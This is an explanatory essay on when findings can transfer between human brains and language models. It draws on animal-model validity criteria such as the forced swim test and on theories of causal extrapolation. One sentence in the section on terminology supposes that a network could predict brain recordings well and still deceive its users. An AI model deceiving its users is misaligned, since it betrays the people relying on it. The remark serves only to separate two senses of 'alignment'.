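# When findings about brains can justifiably transfer to neural networks and back

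## What does it mean to carry a finding from brains to neural networks, or back?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected units, an arrangement their inventors took from the brain. Researchers have since carried findings in both directions. Neuroscientists use networks as models of how people see or understand speech. AI researchers cite results about brains when they design a network or try to work out what a finished one is doing. Much of the recent work concerns the claim that language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process language in something like the way people do.

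Researchers *transfer* a finding when they use it as evidence about a system other than the one they studied. The system they studied is the *source system*, and the one they apply the finding to is the *target system*. Biomedical researchers have long transferred findings from mice to patients, and they have criteria for judging when that is safe. But mice and people inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, and a language model shares no ancestor with either. Whether anything other than shared ancestry can justify a transfer depends first on what each system is, what researchers can measure in it, and what they mean by saying that the two work alike.

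### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and gives some probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is called the word's surprise or surprisal. A probability of 0.5 yields 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 yields 4.6, so unexpected words have higher surprisal. The average surprisal over a text is the loss. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the loss, which raises the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.

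Developers call this stage pre-training. They usually follow it with post-training, which teaches the model to use what it has learned. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the other methods in modern AI only make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. GPT-2, the 2019 model in the example below, had only pre-training.

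Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in material from earlier tokens, the feed-forward term transforms the vector at its own position, and both add to what is already there. After the last layer, a readout turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The values that these vectors take while the model processes a particular text are its *activations*. Parameters stay fixed once training is over, whereas activations change with every sentence. The vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river"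 and after "savings", which is why researchers speak of contextual embeddings. A static embedding gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs.

These systems are large. OpenAI lists 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b. But anyone who has a model's parameters can read every activation exactly, change any of them, and run the same text again.

### What brain recordings pick up

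Nobody can do that with a person. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active neurons use up oxygen, fresh blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects, from outside the head, the weak magnetic fields produced by many neurons active together. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place directly on the surface of the brain, for instance to plan epilepsy surgery. *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods roughly as follows.

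| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | millimetres | seconds | indirect and slow |
| MEG | under a centimetre | milliseconds | location uncertain; largely misses deep structures |
| ECoG | millimetres | under a millisecond | patients only; covers only where the electrodes lie |

Even good brain measurements are coarse compared with those available from a network. Barron, Mars and colleagues (2020) note in *Cross-species neuroscience* that the finest fMRI images combine tens of thousands of neurons in each voxel, the smallest unit of the image, and that the blood response peaks about five seconds after the stimulus. The podcast in the experiment described next had 5,113 words in half an hour. At that pace, the response to a word peaks about fourteen words later, so fMRI is poorly suited to showing that a brain expected a word just before hearing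 it. ECoG can show that, but only in a few patients and only where they have electrodes.

### Behaviour, information, mechanism

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known source of the claim that brains predict the next word, as language models do. The claim can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

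Carrying a finding over can mean that people and models behave alike. Goldstein's team had fifty people go through a transcript of the podcast word by word and type a guess at each upcoming word. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for someone who always guesses "the". The share of people who got a given word right correlated strongly with the probability that GPT-2 gave it (r = 0.79), and in 49.1% of cases the most common human guess was also GPT-2's top choice. This is good evidence about what people can do when asked to guess, but it doesn't show whether they do anything similar when they simply listen, and it is almost no evidence of how they do it. As Feather, Khosla and colleagues point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), two systems can produce the same outputs from very different internal representations.

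A stronger reading is that the two systems carry the same information. For this, Goldstein and colleagues recorded from 1,339 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients, who listened to the same podcast without being told to predict anything. The team fitted a linear regression from each word's embedding to the signal at each electrode, then tested it on words left out of the fitting. With static embeddings, the regression predicted the signal better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. Contextual embeddings from GPT-2 were better than static ones for identifying the word from the brain signal. The usual evidence for shared information comes from regressions like these and from comparisons of which stimuli produce similar activity in each system.

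If the result holds up, brain activity carries some of the same distinctions among words as the model's vectors, partly before the word occurs. The brain may not use these distinctions, since a signal can carry information that no later stage of processing uses. Researchers also disagree about what the early signal reflects, and some doubt that it shows prediction at all.

The strongest reading is that the brain and the network share a mechanism, meaning the parts, operations and organisation that causally produce a phenomenon. For next-word prediction, this would require a population of neurons that combines the preceding words into an expectation, and operations in the model that do the same job in the same way. Those neurons would also have to produce the guesses and the early signal, so that disturbing them would change both. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024)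 uses David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the procedure that achieves it, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. In these terms, sharing a mechanism means sharing a procedure, even though the hardware differs.

Shared information does not establish that a brain and a network organise their processing in the same way. Tosato and colleagues observe that activations correlate with brain activity in models like GPT-2, which read left to right, in models like BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and in older recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from word to word. These procedures differ, so they cannot all be the brain's. Evidence about the order of processing comes somewhat closer, since order is at least part of organisation. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* matches the sequence of layers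 in a language model to the timing of activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language. Still, two processes can run through similar stages in a similar order and do different things at each one. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) likewise treats the prediction of brain recordings as robust across languages, and computational equivalence as a separate and stronger claim.

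Goldstein and colleagues' own conclusion falls somewhere between information and mechanism. They say that brains and models share three "computational principles": predicting the next word before it arrives, using that prediction to register surprise afterwards, and representing words in context. But they also say that the internal mechanisms for processing words differ. In the case of surprise, the shared principle covers operations that look quite different. Training minimises surprise in GPT-2, but the trained model has no built-in step that calculates it when it processes a story. Researchers work it out afterwards from the model's probabilities. In a listener, surprise would be an event in the brain some hundreds of milliseconds after the word.

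The three readings are ranked by how much each claims about the inner workings of the two systems, and so by how much evidence each needs. A stronger reading does not always imply the weaker ones. Feather and colleagues allow that a model might represent things as one particular brain area does even if its overall behaviour is unlike a person's.

Many papers describe a match between a network and a brain as "alignment". Zhang and colleagues use "model–brain alignment" to mean that a model's internal representations help to predict and explain neural responses. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reserves "alignment" for matches that survive strict controls and calls the rest "correspondence". In AI safety, however, alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Neither kind of alignment requires the other. A network could predict brain recordings very well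 and still deceive its users. From here on, *alignment* has only the AI-safety sense, and *brain-model similarity* means any measured correspondence between a network's activations and brain recordings.

### What the finding is for

How similar brains and networks must be for a finding to transfer depends on how the finding will be used. Using it as inspiration requires the least similarity. Tosato and colleagues suggest that developers could give networks sparser connections, as brains have, or "sensitive periods" early in training when some layers learn faster than others. Results alone can justify such a proposal. If the altered network learns better, it hardly matters whether brains have sensitive periods for the same reason, or even whether neuroscientists have understood them correctly.

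*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a recent experiment that, on a cautious reading, is an example of a transfer from brains to networks. Researchers looked for directions shared between a model's activations and fMRI recordings of people doing tasks, then pushed the activations along those directions. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 points across ten models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The accuracy figures are enough to justify the method as engineering, but they don't establish that the models now reason more as people do, because the brain data may simply have helped to pick out a useful direction.

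A finding can also serve as a prediction about the target. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports a case of transfer from network to brain. Researchers used a regression built on a GPT model to find sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in people whose data had not been used to build the regression. This kind of prediction needs a record of success and some reason to think the new case resembles the old ones, but it does not need a shared mechanism. However, researchers who don't know why a regularity holds can't tell where it will stop holding. Predictions that succeed for ordinary sentences in a pre-trained model might fail for unusual sentences, or for the same model after post-training.

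An explanatory claim needs the most evidence, because it says that the target does what it does for the same reasons as the source. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* argues that using a network this way requires, at minimum, showing that its operations and parameters relate to operations in the brain. Otherwise, a researcher has replaced one black box with another. But Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that researchers often draw conclusions about the mind and brain from how closely a model's performance approximates human behaviour or brain activity. Such a match is evidence for the two weaker claims, but it falls short of that minimum.

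The running example has drifted in this direction. Goldstein and colleagues denied that the internal mechanisms were the same. Four years later, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* states as fact that brains and models "share three computations", though it also cites a caution that the features behind the match may be a by-product of next-word prediction. *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* uses the similarity as a premise instead of testing it, giving shared computational principles as a reason to think it reasonable to compare the internal dynamics of four language models with those of human brains.

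### Borrowing a method

Methods can carry over too, and this requires less justification than carrying over a finding. Neurologists learned which parts of the brain are needed for language by studying patients with damage to particular areas, and later by stimulating areas with electric current. Tosato and colleagues list the counterparts in language models. In ablation, researchers remove or fix some of a network's parameters and see what it can no longer do. In steering, they force some of its activations up or down and see how the output changes. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) borrows the word "unit" from neuroscience for a single element of the vector that passes through the layers, and records the activity of these units while the model reads ordinary and shuffled text, much as a physiologist would record from cells.

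Ablation requires a system with parts that one can disable and an outcome that one can measure. It would work on a car engine, so using it on a neural network doesn't presuppose that the network resembles a brain. The experimenter learns about the network by studying the network itself, so no finding has been transferred from one system to the other.

When researchers borrow a method, its pitfalls tend to come with it. Barron and colleagues warn that stimulating neurons with light can drive them outside their normal range, so that researchers learn little from the animal's response about what the circuit normally does. The same concern applies to forcing a network's activations to extreme values. A borrowed method can also bring in an assumption that the two systems are alike. Neuroscientists often record the brain at rest, when a person has no task. *Comparison of Large Language Model with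 Aphasia* applies this idea to language models by measuring the network's activity after it has produced an answer, and explicitly assumes that this activity is comparable to that of a resting brain. But a resting brain keeps firing, while a language model that has finished its answer computes nothing until the next input arrives. The measurement is sound as a description of the network, but interpreting it as the network's version of rest requires separate evidence that the two states correspond.

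## By what criteria does biomedicine judge an animal model?

Researchers who study depression in animals also have to decide when an animal's state corresponds to a patient's. A rat can stop moving or lose weight, but it can't report a low mood. According to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022), William McKinney, a founder of this research, defined an animal model as an experimental preparation developed in one species to study something that happens in another. The animal is the source system and the patient is the target system.

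The forced swim test for depression is an unusually clear example of how a model can meet one criterion and fail another. Porsolt and colleagues devised it in the 1970s. An experimenter puts a rat or mouse into a container of water that it can't stand in or escape from. The animal struggles and swims at first, then floats. The experimenter records how soon it stops swimming and how long it stays still. Animals given an antidepressant beforehand start floating later and float for less time. Porsolt called the floating "behavioural despair" because he assumed the animal had given up hope of escape. More than 6,000 papers have used the test, according to *Differential expression of Dusp1 and immediate early response genes in the hippocampus* (2023).

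### Reliability and internal validity

McKinney and William Bunney proposed the first criteria for animal models of depression in 1969. Infant monkeys separated from their mothers cried and rushed about, then became inactive, much as separated children do. This was part of their evidence that such models were possible. McKinney and Bunney asked for five things: symptoms analogous to those of depressed people, observable and measurable changes in behaviour, agreement between observers, a response to the treatments that help people, and a procedure that others can reproduce.

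Measurable changes, agreement between observers and reproducibility all concern whether the experiment itself is sound. *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (Belzung and Lemoine, 2011) calls this internal validity. It includes randomisation, control groups and blinding (keeping experimenters from knowing which animals had which treatment). External validity concerns whether the result applies beyond the experiment. Reliability is narrower, and *Encore* (Petković and Chaudhury, 2022) defines it as a positive correlation between repeated measurements.

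These are preconditions, because an effect that doesn't exist can't transfer. Sjoberg (2017), in *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, cites a comparison in which 73% of unblinded animal studies supported the researchers' hypothesis, against 21% of double-blind ones. But a sound experiment may still have no bearing on patients. Petković and Chaudhury rate the forced swim test high on reliability, but add that its results depend heavily on the surroundings and the strain of animal. Two laboratories using different strains could therefore each get stable results that contradict the other's.

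### Willner's three kinds of validity

Later authors usually credit McKinney and Bunney with a different list, on which a model should share the causes, symptoms, treatment and biochemistry of the human illness. Belzung and Lemoine found that, of these four, the 1969 paper requires only symptoms and treatment. Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, repeated the usual list, but nobody knew the causes or biochemistry of depression, so nobody could check a model against them. Willner instead assessed eighteen models for predictive, face and construct validity, and most researchers in the field have used these terms since.

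*Predictive validity* concerns how well predictions made from the model succeed. For depression, Willner required that a model respond to effective treatments of pharmacologically diverse types, without missing any effective treatment or responding to an ineffective one. Potency in the model should also correlate with potency in patients, so that if patients need less of one drug than of another, the animals do too. This is harder to satisfy by luck than a yes-or-no match, but antidepressants are poorly suited to testing it because their doses vary too little. Most of the common ones worked at 75 to 150 milligrams a day, whereas the doses of antipsychotic drugs spanned three orders of magnitude.

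The forced swim test did well here. Animals floated less after antidepressants from both established classes, several newer drugs from neither class, and electroconvulsive shock. The rank correlation between potency in the test and potency in patients was 0.58, and Willner found no significant correlation in any other model. The test gave some apparent false negatives. Clomipramine, for example, reduced floating in mice but not in rats, perhaps because rats metabolise it differently from mice and people. The false positives were more worrying, since stimulants, antihistamines and opiates also reduced floating. Some of these drugs make animals move more, and a longer test could distinguish them from antidepressants.

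The record since then may be worse than it looks. According to the NC3Rs, a British body that funds alternatives to animal experiments, all antidepressants in clinical use reduce floating. The Animals in Science Committee's *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), written for the British government, says more cautiously that there is a published report of the effect for every class of licensed antidepressant. That is less than Willner asked for, because a drug class with one positive report may also have had several failures. Those failures may be missing from the literature, since *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* (2023) warns of a bias against publishing negative results. False positives are difficult to count too. Some compounds that did well in the test never reached patients, but the committee points out that developers abandon drugs for many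 reasons besides lack of efficacy.

Predictive validity doesn't require the animal to resemble a patient. In another of Willner's eighteen models, experimenters give the drug yohimbine to mice that nobody considers depressed and test whether an antidepressant makes it more lethal. Many effective antidepressants do, although the correlation with clinical potency is only 0.2.

*Face validity* is the resemblance between the model and the condition. Willner required that antidepressants work only after repeated doses, or work better then, as they do in patients. The model should resemble depression in several respects that are specific to depression and occur together in some recognisable group of patients, and it should have no features that patients lack. Willner granted the forced swim test "some small degree" of face validity because floating is a little like the passivity of some depressed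 people. The timing is a problem because the drugs work in the test within a day, whereas most take weeks to help a patient, but repeated doses do strengthen the effect.

An animal model is not always better for resembling a disorder in more ways. In the *learned helplessness* model of depression, animals given inescapable electric shocks later fail to escape shocks that they could escape. They also move less, eat less, lose weight and become less aggressive. Willner considered this wide range of similarities "an embarrassment". Passivity and a lack of aggression suggest the depressive phase of bipolar disorder, but helpless animals are also anxious, and Willner's sources did not associate anxiety with that kind of depression. So although the model resembled depression in many ways, it did not match any particular group of depressed patients.

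*Construct validity* concerns a model's theoretical rationale. A model has it if it produces the phenomenon for the same reasons as the target. For depression, researchers must be able to interpret both the animal's behaviour and the corresponding feature of depression unambiguously, the two must be homologous, and the feature must have an established empirical and theoretical relationship to depression. Biologists call traits homologous when two species inherited them from a common ancestor, but van den Berg takes Willner to mean similar symptoms that presumably have the same cause.

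The forced swim test fails at the first step, because researchers disagree about what floating means. *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* (2016) recounts an early dispute. Hawkins and colleagues watched rats switch between swimming, diving, climbing and floating, and concluded that floating saves energy. The rats also defecated less on the second day, and Hawkins inferred that they were less afraid because they had been rescued the day before. Porsolt maintained that floating reflects some aspects of depressed mood, but conceded that the procedure is "not a model for depression in the rat".

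Willner thought any construct validity the forced swim test had would have to come from a relationship to learned helplessness, but the evidence for that relationship went only one way. Inescapable shocks made rats float more, but forced swimming did not make them worse at avoiding shocks. Willner judged learned helplessness to be among the four best models overall, but not the forced swim test, even though the swim test had the best match on potency.

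### Belzung and Lemoine's finer set

Construct validity came to cover several ideas. Belzung and Lemoine collected definitions of it from six publications and found that most authors judged a particular model on only one aspect, such as the cause of the illness or the process behind the symptoms. Belzung and Lemoine separated these aspects by treating an illness as a sequence. An organism starts with certain genes. Early experience, such as separation from its mother, may make it vulnerable, and a later event, such as stress in adulthood, may then make it ill. Some mechanism in the ill organism works differently and produces symptoms and biological markers, which treatment reduces. Each of their criteria compares one part of this sequence in the animal with the same part in the patient.

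| Criterion | What should be similar | The forced swim test |
|---|---|---|
| Homological validity | the species, and the strain within it | depends on the animals; strains differ widely |
| Pathogenic validity | the early conditions that create vulnerability, and the later trigger | absent, unless the researcher adds early hardship or chronic stress |
| Mechanistic validity | the cognitive or biological process that produces the symptoms | not met |
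| Face validity | behaviour and biological markers | one symptom; no lasting change in stress hormones |
| Predictive validity | the effect of the trigger on symptoms (induction), and of treatment on symptoms (remission) | weak on induction, as the swim resembles the triggers of depression only in being stressful; strong on remission for established drugs, apart from the timing |

Belzung and Lemoine insist on judging mechanism separately from symptoms, because the same impaired mechanism can lead to different symptoms in a rat and a person as it interacts with the rest of the organism. A model can also do well on predictive validity but not on mechanistic validity, or the reverse. Caffeine can set off panic attacks in people who are prone to them, and an animal model could reproduce that link while the mechanism remained largely unknown. Conversely, removing a rat's olfactory bulbs, which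 process smell, leads to brain changes close to those in depressed patients, but people who lose their sense of smell don't become depressed as a result.

Similarity often depends on function rather than material. Belzung and Lemoine treat a cat that frightens a rat and a bear that frightens a person as the same stimulus, because both are threats. They also accept corticosterone, a rat's stress hormone, as the counterpart of human cortisol. Comparing functions lets researchers apply the criteria to systems built from different materials, but it leaves more to their judgement, since they have to decide which functions are the same.

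### Finding drugs without modelling the illness

A test can respond to the right drugs without being a model of the illness they treat. The Animals in Science Committee says an antidepressant could either switch off the process that causes depression or start another process that compensates for it. A drug that compensates might change the behaviour of an animal that was never depressed. *Investigation of Potential Therapeutic Effects of New Rapid-Acting Antidepressant Drugs* distinguishes screening tests from models of disease and points out that the animals in the test are healthy.

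Sjoberg calls it affirming the consequent to conclude from the drug response that the animals are depressed. The reasoning is that if floating were depression, antidepressants would reduce it, and they do, so floating is depression. This doesn't follow, because the drugs might reduce floating for other reasons. Even so, 70% of researchers who publish studies with the test interpret floating as "depression-like behavior", according to *Differential expression of Dusp1*.

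The missing mechanism matters most for new drugs. The committee calls the forced swim test a "black-box test" and warns that it could miss an effective drug that works by an unfamiliar route. Researchers would have to revalidate it for every new kind of treatment. Petković and Chaudhury rate its predictive validity as strong for classic antidepressants and weak for novel ones. They also find it paradoxical that researchers validate models with existing drugs and then use them to look for treatments for patients whom those drugs don't help. *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* (2024) reports that psychedelics, a newer class of candidate, have had inconsistent effects in the test.

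Regulators and funders now distinguish between uses of the test. The Animals in Science Committee advised in 2023 against using it as a model of depression or to study anxiety, but said it may be justifiable for screening possible antidepressants and studying the biology of stress. The responsible minister confirmed in *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom* (2024) that the Home Office and Britain's public research funder would adopt the recommendations. The NHMRC (2023), Australia's main funder of health research, ruled out using the test as a model of human depression in new projects. The NC3Rs' *Position paper* (2024) accepts that the test is sensitive to many existing antidepressants but questions its selectivity and its sensitivity to new kinds of drug.

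Britain has since tightened its position. In *Replacing animals in science* (2025), the government committed to granting no more licences for the test as a model of depression, and to supporting the validation of alternatives for its other uses. It also expected the regulator to assume by default that the harm to the animals outweighs the benefit. Three licences were still running in April 2026 and will end by 2028, according to a parliamentary debate in Westminster Brief's *Animal testing* (2026). These decisions take suffering into account as well as validity, but the evidence on validity supports the distinction between screening for drugs and modelling depression.

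### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting a conclusion

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, draw a more general distinction between uses of models. A *hypothetical analogical model* suggests ideas about the target that researchers must then test on the target itself. Élie Metchnikoff, for example, arrived at a theory of human immunity after watching mobile cells digest material in a starfish larva, though those cells work quite differently from human immune cells. Such a model needs some demonstrable similarity of function to the target, so merely prompting a good idea is not enough to make something a model.

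LaFollette and Shanks set three conditions for a *causal analogical model*, which is meant to support conclusions about the target. The properties that the model and the target share must be causal, they must be causally connected with the further property that the researcher wants to carry over, and there must be no causally relevant differences between the two systems. They think animal models usually fail the last condition. Their main example is how animals dispose of phenol, a toxic compound. Pigs, rats and people all attach either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it, which makes it soluble so that they can excrete it. People use the sulphate route for 80% of it and the glucuronic acid route for 12%. In rats the figures are 45% and 40%, and pigs rely almost wholly on glucuronic acid. A researcher who knew only that all three species get rid of phenol could not infer which route each one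 uses.

LaFollette and Shanks use the term *modeller's functional fallacy* for inferring that two systems share the same causes because they perform the same function. Birds and mammals both saturate their blood with oxygen, but birds use air sacs to move air through their lungs in one direction, while mammals use a diaphragm to draw it in and out. A network and a listener that both predict the next word could differ as much in how they do it. Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee the same causes either. Rats and mice are close relatives, but tests of whether chemicals cause cancer had the same result in both species for only 70% of substances.

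Checking the third condition also seems circular. Researchers must already understand the human mechanism to know that the animal's matches it, and then they have little left to learn from the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid this circularity in his account of extrapolation.

Defenders of screening tests can object that prediction doesn't need a shared mechanism. In the version of this argument that the Animals in Science Committee sets out for the forced swim test, the test's validity as a screen depends only on whether treatments that work in people have a consistent effect on the animals. If that holds, a positive result is evidence about a new drug and not just a suggestion, even though it explains nothing about depression.

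LaFollette and Shanks anticipated an argument of this kind, which they call "it just works". They reply that a record of success is evidence only about the kind of case that produced it. If most known human carcinogens belonged to one chemical family, finding that they also cause cancer in rats would show little about other chemicals. They add that such records tend to include hits and omit false alarms. In one set of tests, 19 of 20 substances that were probably harmless to people caused cancer in rats.

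The objection shows that a model can do more than suggest hypotheses even without a shared mechanism, but the reply limits this to familiar cases. The forced swim test supports both points, since it gives good results for established drugs and poor results for new kinds.

### The criteria as questions about brains and language models

Belzung and Lemoine designed their criteria for illnesses, and they caution that some, such as pathogenic validity, may not be relevant to normal functions. Understanding language is a normal function, so the table below replaces the origin of an illness with the origin of an ability. It also replaces drugs with any change an experimenter makes to the input or the system itself. The last row is LaFollette and Shanks's third condition.

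| Criterion | A language model as a model of the brain | A brain finding applied to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the correspondence recur with new recordings, and when developers train the same network again? | Does the finding recur in other people and other laboratories? |
| Internal validity | Could something simpler than the network's activations, such as sentence length, explain the match? | Did the brain experiment isolate the cause it names, and does the test on the network have proper controls? |
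| Homological validity | Does this network suit the question, and do other networks give the same answer? | Do the people and brain areas in the study suit the question, and does the finding concern this kind of network at this stage of training? |
| Pathogenic validity, recast as origin | Did the network acquire the ability under conditions like those in which people acquire it? | Does training include anything comparable to the experience that produces the phenomenon in people? |
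| Face validity | Does the network succeed and fail on the same sentences as people, without errors that people never make? | Does the network show the phenomenon at all, and in the same circumstances? |
| Predictive validity: false positives and false negatives | Do changes that alter the network's response also alter the brain's, and do changes that have no effect on the network have none on the brain? | Do interventions that work in brains work in the network, and do those that fail in brains fail there too? |
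| Predictive validity: potency | Do changes with larger effects on the network have larger effects on the brain? | Do interventions with larger effects on brains have larger effects on the network? |
| Construct or mechanistic validity | Do corresponding parts and operations produce the ability in both? | Does the network contain parts that do the same job in the same way as those in the finding? |
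| No causally relevant differences | Does the network have, or lack, anything that would change the result in a brain? | Does the brain have, or lack, anything that would change the result in the network? |

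## How can a transfer be justified without shared ancestry?

Checking for causally relevant differences between a model and its target involves a circularity, which Daniel Steel named the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries*, his 2008 book on how biologists and social scientists transfer findings. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott asks what justifies relying on the model if researchers haven't checked the target, and why they need the model if they have.

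Researchers could assume that a finding carries over unless they know of a reason why it wouldn't, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott objects that this would make transfers easiest to justify in new fields, where researchers know of few differences between the two systems because they know little about either. Researchers could also treat the finding as a hypothesis and test it on the target, but they often use a model because they can't run that test.

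The circle affects the two directions of transfer differently. Nobody can disable a chosen population of neurons in a healthy listener, so neuroscientists might learn something from a network that they can't learn directly, but it is difficult for them to check that the finding applies to brains. In the other direction, researchers can usually run the experiment on the network itself, so a finding about brains mostly helps them choose which experiment to run. It can be more useful if the network doesn't exist yet, if its developer keeps the parameters private, or if the test would cost too much.

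### Comparative process tracing

Steel's solution is that researchers need only partial knowledge of the target. In *comparative process tracing*, they first work out each stage of the mechanism in the source system, from cause to outcome. They then examine the target only at the stages where it is likely to differ in a way that would change the result.

They can save more work if the mechanism has a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect on the outcome must pass. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates this with a chain:

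$$C \rightarrow X \rightarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow B \rightarrow E \rightarrow Y$$

Here $C$ is exposure to a poison, $Y$ is cancer, and the other letters are stages in how the body processes the poison. Suppose the target is most likely to differ from the source at $Z$ and $E$, and that $E$ is a bottleneck. Researchers then only need to check whether exposure still affects $E$ in the target. If it does, any differences at earlier stages did not block the effect. They must still assume that $E$ leads to cancer in the target as it does in the source.

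Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by moulds that grow on spoiled food. It caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is a major cause of liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically test the poison on people, so they compared the stages instead.

| Stage | Rats | Mice | People |
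|---|---|---|---|
| The body converts aflatoxin into a product that can bind to DNA (phase I) | yes | yes, and faster | yes |
| The body makes that product harmless (phase II) | poorly | very effectively | poorly |
| Guanine–cytosine pairs in DNA change to adenine–thymine pairs | yes, in living animals | not part of Steel's comparison | yes, in cells in a dish |

Steel concluded that the rat was a better model than the mouse. Ancestry could not have settled this, because rats and mice are equally close relatives of people. Comparing only phase I would have been misleading, because all three species are alike in that phase. More aflatoxin bound to DNA in human cells than in rats, so Trott suggests that the effect in people may be at least as large as in rats. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, which might account for the difference. Mice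 are not completely immune, since infant mice develop cancer after exposure.

### Does process tracing escape the circle?

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, think Steel is still caught in the circle. The evidence on phase I came from a study that included people, and the evidence on phase II came from human blood samples. Howick and his colleagues argue that the rat study is redundant once researchers have these human studies.

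This objection seems too strong. The human samples showed how people process aflatoxin, but they didn't show that it gives people cancer. The rat studies linked those stages of processing to tumours. Steel's argument only requires the evidence about the target to be insufficient by itself, as the evidence from the human samples was.

Howick and colleagues make a better objection. Researchers may not know whether they have found every path from cause to outcome, and a supposed bottleneck is no help if the intervention can affect the outcome by another path. Doctors once gave antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had set off another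 mechanism that nobody suspected.

Evidence about mechanisms may be better at ruling out a transfer than at supporting one. In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) consider such evidence trustworthy for ruling out an extrapolation but highly questionable for supporting one. One relevant difference can be enough to rule out a transfer, whereas a mechanism that is similar at the stages researchers have checked may still differ at the others.

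Khosrowi argues that the aflatoxin case was also unusually favourable. People had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether one had caused the other. Predicting the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the target is harder. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know if they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people use them for fishing. Where nobody has nets, officials cannot collect statistics on how people use them. Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism, for example by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide, and they can ask residents how they would use a net. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they want to predict how a brain would respond to an intervention that only a network has undergone.

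Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best available, but regards it as a more detailed version of reasoning by analogy and suggests that some transfers may not need process tracing. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, reports that Steel accepted the point about analogy. Steel objected that Guala's earlier work left open, as an empirical question, whether a model carries over, and so didn't solve the problem of the circle. Russo adds that Steel's method, even when it succeeds, shows that a cause has an effect in the target but not by which mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of effects. For brains and networks, a successful comparison would therefore support a prediction, but not the claim that the two work in the same way.

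### What common descent adds

Process tracing saves work only if researchers have good reason to leave some stages unchecked. In the passage that Howick and colleagues quote, Steel bases that judgement on known similarities among related mechanisms "in a class of organisms". For example, a toxicologist knows a lot about how mammals process poisons, and so knows where a rat and a person are likely to differ.

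In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie explain why relatedness is informative. If several related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and its other descendants have probably kept it. One of their examples is the colossal squid, which lives so deep that nobody has measured the metabolic rate of a live one. The biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated the rate from smaller squid in the same family. The estimate implied that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in its waters, so they proposed that it waits for prey instead of chasing it.

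This is *phylogenetic reasoning*. It gives researchers a reason to expect a shared trait before anyone has looked for it in the target, because offspring inherit traits with few changes. Basic features tend to change least, so findings about them are more likely to carry over. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group worked out the mechanics of heredity in fruit flies and applied them to pigeons, cats and plants. The expectation can be wrong. People and pigs, for example, dispose of phenol by different routes. The expectation is also weaker for bacteria, which pass genes between lineages, making their ancestry less clear.

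Brains and neural networks have no common ancestor, so shared ancestry can't justify a transfer between them. Levy and Currie describe another kind of support, called circumstantial evidence. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the giant nerve fibre of a squid and discovered how nerve cells fire. Other researchers had already found that sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and even algae. Hodgkin and Huxley took this broad similarity as a sign that the detailed mechanism might also be the same.

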